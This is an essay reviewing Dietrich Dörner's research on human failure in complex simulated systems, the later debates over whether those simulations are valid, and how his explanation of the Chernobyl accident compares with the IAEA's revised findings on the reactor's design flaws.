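# Dietrich Dörner's "The Logic of Failure" in safety, risk and policy thinking

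## The simulated towns and villages behind the book

*The Logic of Failure* is about the mistakes people make when they manage complicated situations that keep changing. Its author, Dietrich Dörner, is a German psychologist and emeritus professor at the University of Bamberg. He received the Leibniz Prize, Germany's highest research award, in 1986. The German edition, *Die Logik des Misslingens*, came out in 1989 and the English translation in 1996. Readers have used the book to explain industrial accidents, to advise managers and policymakers, and to argue about how to govern technology.

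The book's central claim, as its publisher Hachette Book Group summarises it, is that habits of thought which suited an older, simpler world do great damage in the present one. In an earlier lecture on thinking and acting under uncertainty, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (1983), Dörner compared the human mind to the antlers of an extinct giant deer, which were three metres across and made a fine weapon but hindered the animal in undergrowth. He wanted to know whether human thinking is similarly ill-suited to the complex cities, markets and machines it has produced. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the English edition, found the book "challenging, though preliminary", a description that also fits the experiments.

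### Microworlds and complex situations

Dörner's evidence comes mainly from microworlds, computer simulations of a town, firm or other system that a participant tries to manage over many rounds. In his lecture he explained, with some humour, that politicians and managers dislike having a psychologist watch them work and that their biographies have gaps. He added that letters to newspapers mainly show that the writers believe they could do the politicians' jobs better, so he and his colleagues used simulations to let people try.

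A participant read a briefing that mixed important problems with trivial ones, asked for any other information that seemed useful, and decided what to do without being given a list of options. The computer then worked out the consequences, and the next round began from there. The researchers recorded the questions and reasoning on audio or video tape, then counted how often particular elements occurred and which tended to follow which. This work began in the 1970s and founded the research field of complex problem solving.

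Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, list five features of the situations the field studies. There are many variables, and they depend on one another, so a measure aimed at one also changes others. The situation develops over time. Some variables, or their current values, are hidden from the person in charge, which is called intransparency. The person also has several goals, some of which conflict. For example, a mayor who decides to build flats has to find the money, perhaps from the town's factory. The flats take years to finish, and the number of people looking for one changes in the meantime. The mayor may not find out until late that residents mainly wanted work.

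### Famine in Tanaland

Tanaland is an invented region of Africa. Dörner gave 12 participants dictatorial powers over it and asked them to improve the wellbeing of its inhabitants. In six planning sessions spread over ten simulated years, they could introduce new measures or revise old ones.

Most participants began sensibly. They brought in artificial fertiliser and better medical care, and some built irrigation systems or dams. Food became more plentiful, fewer people died and more children were born. According to a blog's account of *The Logic of Failure*, the first three sessions went well.

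The trouble arose because the population and the food supply grew in different ways. A population that grows by a fixed percentage adds more people each year than the year before, whereas a load of fertiliser or a new field raises the harvest only once, by a certain amount. Better medicine sped up population growth. Better farming fed the extra people for a while, which hid the widening gap between the population and the harvest. Meanwhile, the region was using up its limited groundwater and losing topsoil as growing herds stripped the ground of plants. Famine typically broke out around the 88th month. The farming population then fell below its starting level, and most of the sheep, goats and cattle died.

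One participant finished with a stable population and a better standard of living, so the task was possible, and any participant could get the necessary figures by asking. But according to the same account, Dörner's team had built Tanaland to probe the weak points of human judgement and expected most people to fail. The experiment therefore gives good examples of how a well-meant policy can produce a disaster, but with 12 participants and a simulation built to be hard, it can't show how often real administrators cause one.

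### The mayors of Lohhausen

The second experiment, Lohhausen, was larger and had more varied outcomes. In his section headings, Dörner gave Tanaland a "lamentable fate" and Lohhausen a "not quite so lamentable" one. Lohhausen, called Greenvale in the English edition, is a small Central European town with a bank, shops, medical practices and a town-owned watch factory. Each participant was mayor for ten simulated years. According to a weblog summary, *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), 48 people served as mayor, and many ended with high unemployment, failing businesses and unhappy citizens, while others governed well.

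Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, describes how the simulation was run. The program contained more than 2,000 interconnected variables, far more than anyone could absorb in eight two-hour sessions (Dörner and Funke give the total time as ten hours). The researchers deliberately gave the mayors a vague goal, which was to see that the town prospered. The mayors never used the computer themselves. Instead, they told an experimenter which measures to take and asked the experimenter questions, which were answered in as much detail as each question implied.

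In his lecture Dörner compared the most successful mayors with the least successful. The good mayors decided what they wanted and pursued it fairly consistently, so their pattern of decisions was similar from one session to the next, while the bad ones kept changing direction. Both groups asked questions in much the same way at the start. Later the good mayors asked fewer but more detailed questions, and they tended to repeat the answers. For example, a good mayor who was told that 353 school-leavers had no apprenticeship would repeat the number.

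Good mayors also made more decisions, both overall and for each aim, and they supported a main measure with others. For example, they would pair a housing programme with a way of paying for it. Bad mayors issued single orders that had little to do with one another. A student's post on the book, *The Logic of Failure Response*, adds that the good participants asked "why" more often than "what" and thought about effects on other parts of the town. They also stopped to examine their own way of working much more often than the bad mayors did. Scores on standard intelligence tests did not distinguish the two groups, though later researchers disputed this result.

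Dörner attributed the mayors' results to their habits of thought, but the results may also have affected how they thought, since a mayor whose town is collapsing has more emergencies to handle and less time to reflect. Buchner raises a related doubt about self-confidence, which correlated with success in Lohhausen. The researchers had measured it after the task, and a later study by Joachim Funke found that a questionnaire on people's sense of control matched performance much better when they filled it in afterwards than beforehand, because they were partly remembering how well they had done. Buchner also points out that confidence may have mattered in Lohhausen simply because the mayors had to get everything by talking to an experimenter.

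### The catalogue of errors

The errors Dörner describes are easiest to follow in the order people make a decision, starting with the goal. Unclear goals are often comparatives, such as making a housing estate "more liveable" or a software package "more user-friendly". Dörner argued that such words are a sign that speakers do not yet know what they want. Without a clear goal, people slip into repair-service behaviour, fixing whichever fault is most visible. The mayors of Lohhausen learned at the outset that many young people were out of work and that the swimming pool needed new tiles. A mayor would show repair-service behaviour by dropping youth unemployment because bathers complained more loudly about the tiles.

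Attention can go wrong in two opposite ways. In thematic vagabonding, a person jumps from one problem to the next and finishes none. Dörner charted a bad participant doing this within a single hour and, for comparison, a good participant who stayed with each subject and returned to it after digressions. In encysting, a person retreats into one small, manageable part of the problem. One ruler of Tanaland decided the region needed irrigation and became so absorbed in building the system that they stopped paying attention to the rest of the country.

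People's predictions suffer because they extend the present in a straight line. Dörner's chapter on time uses the familiar example of water lilies. If lilies double their area every day and will cover a pond on the thirtieth day, they cover half of it on the twenty-ninth and an eighth on the twenty-seventh. An onlooker on the twenty-seventh day who expects the same daily increase as before sees no urgency.

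Dörner uses "methodism", a word he took from the military theorist Clausewitz, to mean applying a routine that worked before without checking whether conditions have changed. In an example from the book that Daily Speculations quotes, a simulated fire chief follows the rule "Brigades should at all times be widely distributed over the district". The rule works in some conditions of wind, water and fire, but in others the chief should do the opposite. People often neglect side effects because some of their goals are already met and so go unstated. A reader's summary, *notes on the logic of failure* (2016), gives the example of a person who sets out to stop insects eating the crops and may forget the unspoken second aim of leaving the local ecosystem intact.

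The last error is failing to check results. Dörner calls this ballistic action, because a cannonball can't be steered once it has been fired. In *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, Dörner and Güss (2022) describe a team that spent heavily to change the diet of a simulated cattle-herding people. The campaign worked, and people ate less beef. The team could have sold the spare cattle, but its members had moved on to other problems and never checked the result.

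### Why people make these errors

Part of Dörner's explanation is that people can take in and process only a little new information at a time, even though they store enormous amounts in long-term memory. An unfamiliar, fast-changing system supplies more new information than they can attend to, so some process must select what they attend to next.

Dörner modelled that choice as a competition between unfinished tasks. Each task's pull on the person depends on its importance, rises as its deadline approaches and falls away once the deadline has passed. The pull also weakens when work on the task goes badly. A person who expects to succeed therefore stays with a task until it is done, while a person who expects to fail gives it up early and switches to another. In Dörner's calculations, changing only the person's estimate of his or her own effectiveness was enough to turn orderly work into vagabonding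 or encysting. He ran the model on a computer and thought its behaviour looked human, but he left open whether it could predict what an actual person would do.

When people's estimate of their own effectiveness falls far enough, they feel helpless and show what Dörner calls the emergency reaction. Dörner and Funke describe three changes. People think at a lower level, with less self-reflection and more stereotyped ideas. They act faster, take more risks, break rules more readily and look for ways out. They also form sweeping hypotheses and don't test them. In the lecture, Dörner supposed that this reaction becomes more likely as expected effectiveness falls, and that aggression appears first and flight or resignation later. He considered the pattern a relic that helped people facing a sabre-toothed tiger but doesn't help with dangers they learn of by telex.

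Dörner describes participants turning a simulated village into a forced-labour camp behind barbed wire and threatening factory workers with execution for "sabotage" when production fell. One responded to news of a famine by saying that people would have to tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. Others developed headaches, forgot appointments, or began debating the experiment's purpose with the experimenter. Dörner reports that aggression and flight were significantly more common among the unsuccessful participants, though the lecture gives no counts.

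The third part of the explanation, the wish to feel competent, has grown in importance over the years. Dörner and Güss compare the feeling of competence to the level of liquid in a tank. Failure and surprise lower it, and people then do whatever will raise it again, whether or not that helps with the task. For example, copying out tables of sales figures feels like work and carries no risk of a wrong decision. Dörner and Güss argue that motives and emotions, rather than cognitive limits, are the main cause of the errors, a stronger position than Dörner took in 1983. They inferred these motives from what people said and did, without measuring anyone's sense of competence, and they leave testing the theory to later studies.

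### A cold store with a slow thermometer

People can fail to control a system with far fewer than 2,000 variables, such as Dörner's cold-store task, which has one thermometer and one control. *Oh no, the forest is burning!* (Smith, Hermida and Güss, 2022) describes a version in which the participant manages a supermarket whose automatic cooling has broken down. The participant turns a wheel marked from 0 to 200 and tries to hold the store at 4 degrees Celsius through 100 cycles of eight seconds each. The task is difficult because of feedback delay. The temperature does not respond at once when the wheel moves, and someone who sees no response is apt to turn the wheel further.

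A simplified calculation illustrates what follows. (It is not the formula inside Dörner's program.) Let x(t) be the temperature error at step t, meaning the actual temperature minus the target. Suppose that the correction taking effect at each step is proportional to the error two steps earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−2)

The number k measures how strongly the manager reacts. The store begins 4 degrees too warm. The calculation also needs temperatures for the two previous steps, and these are set to 4 degrees too warm as well.

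| Step | Error with k = 1 | Error with k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | −4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | −8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | −8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 13 | −28 | 0.7 |
| 17 | 56 | 0.4 |

With k = 1 the manager tries to remove the whole error at once. The store reaches the target at step 1, but two more corrections, both based on the old readings of 4 degrees, have yet to take effect, and they drive it to 8 degrees below the target. The manager again corrects the whole error, with the same delay, and every swing is larger than the last. With k = 0.1 the error shrinks slowly towards zero and never overshoots.

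Without the delay, k = 1 would be the perfect setting, since x(1) = 4 − 4 = 0 and no further correction would follow. With the delay, the swings die out only if k is below about 0.62. The energetic manager has the right target and an accurate thermometer, and the only mistake is treating an old reading as current.

### The list of 24 errors

In 2022, Dörner and C. Dominik Güss, a psychologist at the University of North Florida, extended the catalogue to 24 errors. They drew on three microworlds that are difficult in different ways. CHOCO FINE, a simulated chocolate company in Vienna with more than 1,000 variables, overwhelms the player with information. MORO, which has 65 variables, is about semi-nomadic herders at the edge of the Sahara. Its dangers, such as falling groundwater and overgrazing, build up slowly and largely out of sight. In WINFIRE, which has 30 variables and lasts about 15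 minutes, fires break out in unpredictable places and spread fast.

Seventy-five German and Austrian managers on training courses played CHOCO FINE, MORO or both, and 535 students from Brazil, Germany, India, the Philippines and the United States played WINFIRE. A further 114 German and American students played MORO. Dörner and Güss watched the participants, took notes and sorted what they saw into six steps, from noticing a problem to reviewing the outcome. They compare this method to an ethnographer's. They chose it partly because an observer in the laboratory can watch a decision before its result is known, whereas researchers who study real disasters start from the bad outcome and look back for mistakes.

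The paper gives one example of each error. One MORO team sprayed against the tsetse fly, which carries a cattle disease, and found that the fly count had only risen from about 30,000 to 30,500. The team concluded that the insecticide was useless and stopped spraying. But the spraying had been holding the numbers steady, and after it stopped, the flies multiplied and the cattle died. Another team calculated that 1,000 cattle growing at 25 per cent a year would yield 250 animals, more than the 150 its people slaughtered, so it sold the rest of the herd. The calculation left out disease, the growing human population and the fact that very young cattle do not breed. The team then had to spend heavily to build the herd back up to the roughly 2,800 animals it needed.

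Almost any failure will match some entry on the list, which includes both overplanning and underplanning, and both putting off decisions and rushing into them. This limits its use for diagnosis. Dörner and Güss concede part of this problem, noting that gathering more information or sticking to a method is sometimes a mistake and sometimes exactly right, depending on the situation. They also did not compare managers with students or count how often each error occurred, so an error made by hundreds of participants would take up one line, as would an error made by a single team.

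## Whether results from simulations hold for real decisions

Dörner's experiments matter outside the laboratory only if people manage real organisations much as they manage simulated ones. Psychologists have studied parts of this question for four decades, often with the Tailorshop, a simulated shirt factory that Dörner designed with the help of a business expert. Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell (2017), in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, call the Tailorshop probably the most commonly used task in the field.

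### A shirt factory as a test

Players run the factory for 12 simulated months. Each month they can buy machines and materials, hire workers, and set wages, the shirt price and the advertising budget. The computer then calculates the effects, many of which are indirect. Higher wages, for example, cost money but motivate workers to produce more shirts. The simulation has 24 variables, of which players can see 21 (Brand, Todorovikj and Ragni, 2024, *Predicting complex problem solving performance in the tailorshop scenario*). Players usually practise for six simulated months, then start a second run, which is scored by the company's value at the end.

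A score makes players easier to compare than in Lohhausen, where the mayors had only a vague goal. But each run gives only one result, because the months within it are not separate tests. Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, point out that a player could set the factory up perfectly in the first month, do nothing afterwards and still earn a perfect score for every month.

### Intelligence and knowledge

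Dörner and his colleagues dismissed what they called "test intelligence". Intelligence tests consist of short puzzles that stay the same while people solve them, and the scores did not predict who would do well in the early simulations. The group concluded that the simulations measured a separate ability, which Dörner named operative intelligence. Dörner and Funke recall that the mayors who succeeded in Lohhausen were those who could stay calm and switch between analysing details and looking at the whole.

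Later studies did find a connection between intelligence and performance in simulations. Kyllonen and colleagues report that Stadler and colleagues pooled 60 samples with more than 13,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.43, where 0 means that two scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. For simulations with many variables, the correlation was 0.34.

Part of the disagreement is statistical. Lohhausen had 48 mayors, and if the true correlation is 0.34, a study of that size will miss it about one time in three by the usual 5 per cent standard of significance. Unreliable scores make a miss more likely, because

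observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

In one study, single Tailorshop runs had a reliability of 0.67. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.50 between intelligence and performance would appear as about 0.41, even if the intelligence test were perfectly reliable.

That study is the older of two reported by Süß and Kretzschmar (2018) in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*. In 1990, 137 pupils from Berlin high schools each ran two versions of the Tailorshop with different starting conditions, and the researchers combined the results. Beforehand, the pupils took a long intelligence test with separate scores for abilities such as reasoning, memory and speed. They also took tests on general economics and on how this particular factory worked.

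In the newer study, from 2010 and 2011, 152 students at the University of Magdeburg managed FSYS, a simulated forestry company with 85 variables, for 50 simulated months. FSYS uses invented names for trees, pests and fertilisers, so knowing about real forests is little help. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with success.

| Measure | Shirt factory | Forestry company |
|---|---|---|
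| General intelligence | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Reasoning | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| General knowledge of the subject | 0.36 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Knowledge of the simulation itself | 0.51 | 0.51 (tested afterwards) |

In the shirt factory simulation, general intelligence predicted performance less well than reasoning did, because it averages in abilities that the task hardly uses, such as speed. A researcher who used overall IQ scores, a single run of the simulation and a few dozen participants could therefore easily find no link between intelligence and performance.

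Knowledge of the factory predicted success better than reasoning did. When the researchers took knowledge into account, reasoning had no significant direct effect, which suggests that good reasoners did well mainly because they had worked out more about how the factory functioned. However, these pupils were unusually well informed, because all had explored the Tailorshop in a similar study a year earlier and about two-thirds had extra opportunities to learn about it before the knowledge test. The forestry students took their test after playing, so their 0.51 may partly reflect what they learned during the game.

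These results count against the claim that intelligence is irrelevant, although a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in players' scores. They also weaken the case for an ability separate from intelligence. People with such an ability should do well across different simulations, but in an experiment that Süß and Kretzschmar describe, students' scores on the Tailorshop and on simulations of a power plant and a high-technology company correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. Intelligence tests explained almost everything the three scores had in common.

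Dörner and Funke reply that complex problem solving should not be reduced to the final result, since the detours and errors along the way may reveal more about how a person thinks. This fairly describes what interested Dörner, but he still used results to decide which mayors were good.

### MicroDYN and the move to small systems

Other researchers dealt with the unreliable scores by making the simulations much smaller and using more of them. In MicroDYN, the most common test of this kind, a participant spends around five minutes on each of about ten systems, which have up to three inputs and about as many outputs. One system is about coaching a handball team. Its inputs have labels such as "training A" and "training B", so knowing about handball doesn't help.

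Schoppek and Fischer (2015), in *Complex problem solving—single ability or complex phenomenon?*, describe the procedure. The participant changes the inputs freely and watches the outputs, then draws a diagram of which input affects which output. After that, he or she has four steps in which to bring the outputs to given target values. An invented system with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂, shows what this involves:

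y₁(t+1) = y₁(t) + 2·x₁(t)

y₂(t+1) = y₂(t) − x₁(t) + 3·x₂(t)

Setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0 raises y₁ by 2 and lowers y₂ by 1. Setting x₁ to 0 and x₂ to 1 raises y₂ by 3 and does not change y₁. After these two moves, a strategy researchers call "vary one thing at a time", the participant knows the whole system. To raise both outputs by 4, he or she sets x₁ to 2, which raises y₁ by 4 and lowers y₂ by 2, and sets x₂ to 2, which raises y₂ by 6.

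The case for such tests is that ten separate systems give a far more reliable score than one long run, and that subject knowledge hardly affects the score. The tests also fit into a school timetable, and PISA, the international comparison of school pupils, used tasks of this type in 2012. According to Schoppek and Fischer, MicroDYN typically explains about 5 per cent of the differences in school grades beyond what reasoning tests explain. Two of its defenders, Greiff and Martin, argue that research with the large simulations never isolated a measurable ability. They think a large simulation mainly adds a test of knowledge about its subject, such as how companies work.

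Joachim Funke helped develop the small systems and became one of their main critics. Funke and colleagues point out that the same strategy, varying one thing at a time, solves nearly every MicroDYN item. In one study, using that strategy and understanding the system correlated at 0.97, so the two scores measured practically the same thing. Dörner and Funke find it hard to imagine a business manager solving problems this way. They also argue that a test of complex problem solving must be able to produce the emergency reaction, and a series of five-minute puzzles gives people little reason to panic. Schoppek and Fischer add that most MicroDYN systems have no side effects among the outputs and no conflicting goals, and that participants can see the system's structure by the time they have to control it.

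There is little workplace evidence for either kind of test, but it is stronger for Tailorshop, the shirt factory simulation. Funke and colleagues report that, after allowing for reasoning, scores on MicroDYN-type tests are not significantly related to job complexity and explain about 1 per cent of the differences in wages. Tailorshop scores still correlated with ratings of job performance, at 0.22 in one study and 0.29 in another. Süß and Kretzschmar describe a study that predicted police officers' job performance over 20 months. Intelligence explained 7.3 per cent of the differences between officers, performance in two simulations explained a further 3.9 per cent, and knowledge gained from playing them another 3.0 per cent. This is some of the most direct evidence that microworlds measure something relevant to work, though the effect is small.

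### Business owners, politicians and students

A link between simulation scores and job ratings does not show that people at work make the errors Dörner described. In 1993, Dörner and the psychologist Berndt Brehmer were optimistic that microworlds would bridge the gap between laboratory and field. By 2017, Dörner and Funke thought only some simulations did so, and they warned that a one-hour exercise on "a random Friday afternoon" takes society's problems out of their context.

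Many participants in these simulations have been students doing a job they had never done. In *Comparing Business Experts and Novices in Complex Problem Solving*, Güss, Edelstein and colleagues (2017) had 25 small-business owners, 49 business students and 66 psychology students run a simulated chocolate company, CHOCO FINE. After 19 simulated months, only 9 per cent of participants had more money than they started with. The owners lost the least and the psychology students the most. This difference only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and there was no significant difference in a second analysis, which compared how the groups' finances developed over time.

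The groups did behave differently. The owners averaged 28 minutes on the first two simulated months, compared with 20 for the business students and 18 for the psychology students. The owners adjusted their advertising and staffing almost every month, while the students did so every second or third month. Players who adjusted more often tended to finish with more money. Güss and colleagues conclude that experience made the owners more flexible and that they did not fall into methodism.

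This finding is hard to reconcile with Lohhausen, where the bad mayors kept changing direction. Both findings may be right, since a player can adjust an advertising budget without abandoning an aim. But an observer cannot distinguish flexibility from thematic vagabonding without knowing what the player is trying to do, and this study recorded only the decisions.

Dörner and Funke accept that theories in this field should specify which people they apply to, and that research with experts is quite different from research on tasks that need no prior knowledge.

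In *Breaking through the ‘wall of complexity’ in a politically themed microworld*, Béchard, Hodgetts and colleagues (2025) tested serving politicians. According to Thot Cursus' *The wall of complexity* (2025), 12 members of Quebec's National Assembly, 8 Quebec City councillors and 33 citizens took part. Each governed a simulated country and tried to win re-election while keeping its finances stable. The politicians generally said they knew more about politics, but they performed no better than the citizens, and both groups did only slightly better than randomly generated decisions.

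Béchard and colleagues conclude that politicians and citizens alike run into a "wall of complexity". But when hardly anyone beats chance, a simulation cannot reveal much difference between skilled and unskilled players. The study included only 20 politicians, so it could also have missed a moderate difference. Politicians at work can also consult advisers and colleagues. Süß and Kretzschmar make a similar point about the Tailorshop, noting that real executives spend more than 80 per cent of their time communicating orally, which the simulation does not require.

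### Who writes the rules, and who explains the failures

Players succeed in a simulation by doing what its equations reward, and psychologists often wrote those equations. In notes on the website Scattered Thoughts, a reader objects that the experimenters seem to have had a lot of room to influence which behaviour succeeded in Dörner's simulated towns and villages. Süß and Kretzschmar agree that psychologists built many simulations without validating them properly, and they want experts in each subject to help build them. Experts have already helped with some. Engineers from a coal-fired power station worked on the simulated power plant, and Dörner developed both CHOCO FINE and the Tailorshop with help from people in business.

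The 1990 results are also mildly reassuring, because pupils who knew more economics did better in the Tailorshop. This suggests that the simulated shirt factory's equations bear some resemblance to a real business, but it doesn't support Tanaland or Lohhausen, which use different equations.

Another objection in the same notes is that Dörner analysed the behaviour after the fact. A participant makes so many decisions in a long simulation that a researcher who knows the town collapsed can nearly always find one that seems to explain the collapse. Dörner and Güss watched each decision before its result was known. This keeps hindsight out of the original observations, but hindsight can still affect which ones researchers later choose to report. Dörner and Funke argue that experimental control becomes harder as the environment becomes more complex, so they want researchers to also use other methods,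 including historical case studies and records of people thinking aloud.

A stricter approach is to predict behaviour in advance. Dörner's PSI theory tries to explain how thinking, motives and emotions work together, but Gonzalez (2025), in *Complex Problem Solving and Dynamic Decision Making*, doubts that it can make such predictions. Although Dörner's group once compared 30 people exploring a simulated island with 30 computer agents based on PSI, Gonzalez considers the theory too imprecise to turn into a working algorithm.

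Gonzalez prefers a theory she helped to develop, in which people value an option by averaging its past outcomes, giving more weight to those that come to mind easily. The theory makes precise predictions but largely leaves out motives and emotions, which Dörner and Güss consider the main causes of error. Gonzalez does consider some findings from microworlds well established, including that people generally handle long feedback delays poorly and have difficulty learning under time pressure.

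### Culture

How people respond to a problem also depends partly on where they come from, at least in some tasks. Smith and colleagues asked students in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines and the United States to think aloud while they controlled the cold store and fought fires in the WINFIRE simulation. The researchers then looked at what the students said right after they noticed a problem.

In the cold store, 41 per cent of the Germans' next statements were about planning, deciding or acting, compared with 26 per cent for the Americans and 19 per cent for the Brazilians. The Filipino students were more likely to describe the problem further or look for information. In WINFIRE the countries did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that this is because players can see where a fire is burning and which way the wind is blowing. They suggest that the cold store's delayed response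 is puzzling and so leaves more room for habits learned from culture.

The samples came from only two universities in each country, and 70 per cent of the participants were studying psychology. Some participants, especially the Filipinos, found thinking aloud unusual and uncomfortable, which may have affected what they said.

Dörner and Funke include cultural differences among the things a theory of complex problem solving has to explain. They cite a comparison in which Brazilians accepted a problem as described and were optimistic about the outcome, while Germans asked more about its background and were less optimistic. If people in different countries approach problems differently, a list of errors based on one country's participants may be a poor guide to which errors are common elsewhere.

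### Training and transfer

If the simulations exercise a general skill, practice on several of them should help with a new one. Kretzschmar and Süß (2015), in *Training of complex problem solving competence*, tested this with 110 university students, comparing a control group with students who had trained for up to seven hours on five simulations. On a sixth simulation, the training affected how students acquired knowledge about the system but not how they applied it.

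This result fits Dörner's view of complexity. Dörner and Funke cite it as evidence that no strategy works across many different situations, and say that performance improves only with specific feedback. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to use his experiments to train managers. If practice in five simulations does little to improve a person's control of a sixth, there is little reason to expect it to improve how they run a real company.

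Developers are still building microworlds. Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *CODEM*, describe an online platform for research, training and staff selection. A researcher can change the number of variables, the length of the delays or the amount of hidden information to find out which feature makes people fail. For training, an automated tutor monitors play and intervenes when players merely react to the latest figures. At the end, the program compares each player's predictions with what happened.

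Tremblay and colleagues describe complexity as a fundamental barrier to human thinking, but they also present CODEM as a way to help people cope with it. They report that trained participants explored more, anticipated more and made better use of feedback in a simulation. They give no results on whether these participants later made better decisions at work.

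## Chernobyl and the study of human error

Dörner also used his findings to explain the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. When his book first appeared, the official account blamed the control room operators. Investigators have since reinterpreted much of the evidence, so his explanation needs checking against their current view.

### The accident as Dörner told it

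The accident happened during a safety test. If the station lost its outside power supply, the diesel generators would need two or three minutes to take over. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could still run the cooling pumps in the meantime.

In Dörner and Güss's retelling, the plan was to lower the reactor to about 25 per cent of its capacity. The operators controlled the reduction by hand instead of automatically, and the power fell below 10 per cent, where the reactor was unstable. They went ahead with the test anyway. They had limited time and had probably broken safety rules before without harm. They also overrode automatic protections and pulled out nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the nuclear reaction. Two explosions then destroyed the core.

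Dörner thought the Chernobyl operators behaved like the participants in his experiments. They over-corrected, like people in the cold-store experiment who turn the wheel too far, and they ignored the side effects of their own measures. They were also confident. Salge, in *Lessons from the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident*, quotes Dörner's remark that these respected experts "had just won an award" for keeping their reactor running without interruption. Dörner thought such people learn to break safety rules because doing so makes the work easier at once and usually has no bad consequences. He concluded that the immediate causes of the accident were entirely psychological and amounted to "human failure".

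Salge built a small simulation of this learning process. A worker with too many tasks starts skipping rules, which Salge assumes doubles the worker's productivity. Each success encourages more skipping, until an accident at step 85 makes the worker careful again. The simulation shows that Dörner's explanation is consistent, but because Salge chose the numbers, the result is not evidence of what the operators at Chernobyl had learned.

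### How the reactor's design contributed

In August 1986 Soviet scientists explained the accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and the agency's safety advisers found their account plausible. The advisers' first report placed the root cause in "the so-called human element", a phrase that Meshkati's *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems’ Accidents* quotes. In 1992 the advisers revised their view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident*, better known as INSAG-7. By then they had two further Soviet reports and several years of outside analysis, which drew attention to two flaws in the reactor.

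One flaw was that the reaction sped up when the cooling water turned to steam. Salge explains this with the ratio

k = neutrons produced ÷ neutrons used up or lost

A chain reaction is steady when k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before, is 1. If k rises to 1.01, the number of neutrons grows 2.7-fold in 100 generations, and at 0.99 it drops to about a third. Fission in these reactors depends on slow neutrons. In most Western reactors, water both cools the core and slows the neutrons, so the reaction dies down if the water boils away. At Chernobyl, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, and the water mainly absorbed them. More steam therefore raised k, which produced more heat and still more steam.

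The other flaw was in the control rods. Each had a section that absorbed neutrons and, below it, a section of graphite. When the operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. In an emergency shutdown, the graphite moved down first and pushed out that water, which had been absorbing neutrons, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

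Engineers had discovered this effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a station of the same type in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other stations about it and promised to change the rods, but did not. The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably decisive at Chernobyl, although they say nobody knows for certain what started the final surge of power.

### Which accusations the advisers withdrew

The advisers also re-examined the list of rules that the operators had supposedly broken. The power levels in the table are in megawatts of heat, and 700 megawatts is about 22 per cent of the reactor's full power.

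| Accusation in 1986 | Advisers' view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The operators ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade. | No such rule existed, though there should have been one. |
| An operator's error made the power fall to 30 megawatts. | Newer reports suggest there was no operator error as such. |
| The operators switched off the emergency cooling system. | The chief engineer had authorised this, and it did not affect the accident. Leaving the system off for about 11 hours still showed a poor attitude to safety. |
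| The operators blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines. | Normal procedures required this at low power, and that shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor. |
| The operators ran all eight main cooling pumps at full flow. | No document forbade using all eight, but the flow through some of them broke the limits. |
| The operators left too few control rods in the core. | This was true, and more dangerous than the advisers had realised. |

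The advisers still faulted the operators. When the team could not raise the reactor's power back to the planned 700 megawatts, it changed the test on the spot, without approval, and began at 200. The advisers called this the most reprehensible of the operators' actions and wrote that the staff "did not stop and think". But they now gave more weight to the reactor's design and to safety culture, the attitudes and practices that put safety first. They found this culture lacking among Soviet designers and regulators as well as at the station.

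Some of the technical details remain in dispute. In the trade magazine NEI, Anatoly Dyatlov, the station's former deputy chief engineer, rejected the revised account's claim that the high coolant flow had made the water start boiling at the bottom of the core. Dyatlov had gone to prison over the accident, so he had a personal stake in the question.

### How much of Dörner's explanation survives

In 2022 Dörner and Güss still called human error the "principal cause" of the disaster. They wrote that a reactor should never run below 20 per cent of its capacity and treated the decision to carry on as a violation of safety rules. The IAEA's advisers had withdrawn a similar accusation 30 years earlier. The two works Dörner and Güss cite on Chernobyl date from 1986 and 1990, before that withdrawal.

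Dörner and Güss also say that the Western nuclear industry blamed the reactor's poor design, which is only partly right. According to another article in NEI, Western spokesmen stressed how different their own reactors were but also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error.

Over-correction is now the weakest part of Dörner's explanation. One of the Soviet commissions could not establish why the power fell to 30 megawatts and reported that the operators had been unable to control the power. Dyatlov told the IAEA's advisers that the control system was not working properly. If that is right, the closest parallel with the cold store disappears, because the power did not fall as a result of someone turning a control too far.

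The claim that the operators ignored side effects holds up better, but the design made those effects very hard to see. The fewer rods there were in the core, the more strongly steam sped up the reaction. The operators didn't know this and thought the minimum number of rods was there to help them balance the power across the core. They probably didn't know how many rods they effectively had in the core either, because the computer that worked this out was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation. At low power they could also have no readings from inside the core, while having to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour.

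In Dörner's terms, this was intransparency combined with delayed feedback. His experiments help explain why capable people would fail in such a control room, but they support criticism of its builders at least as much as criticism of its operators.

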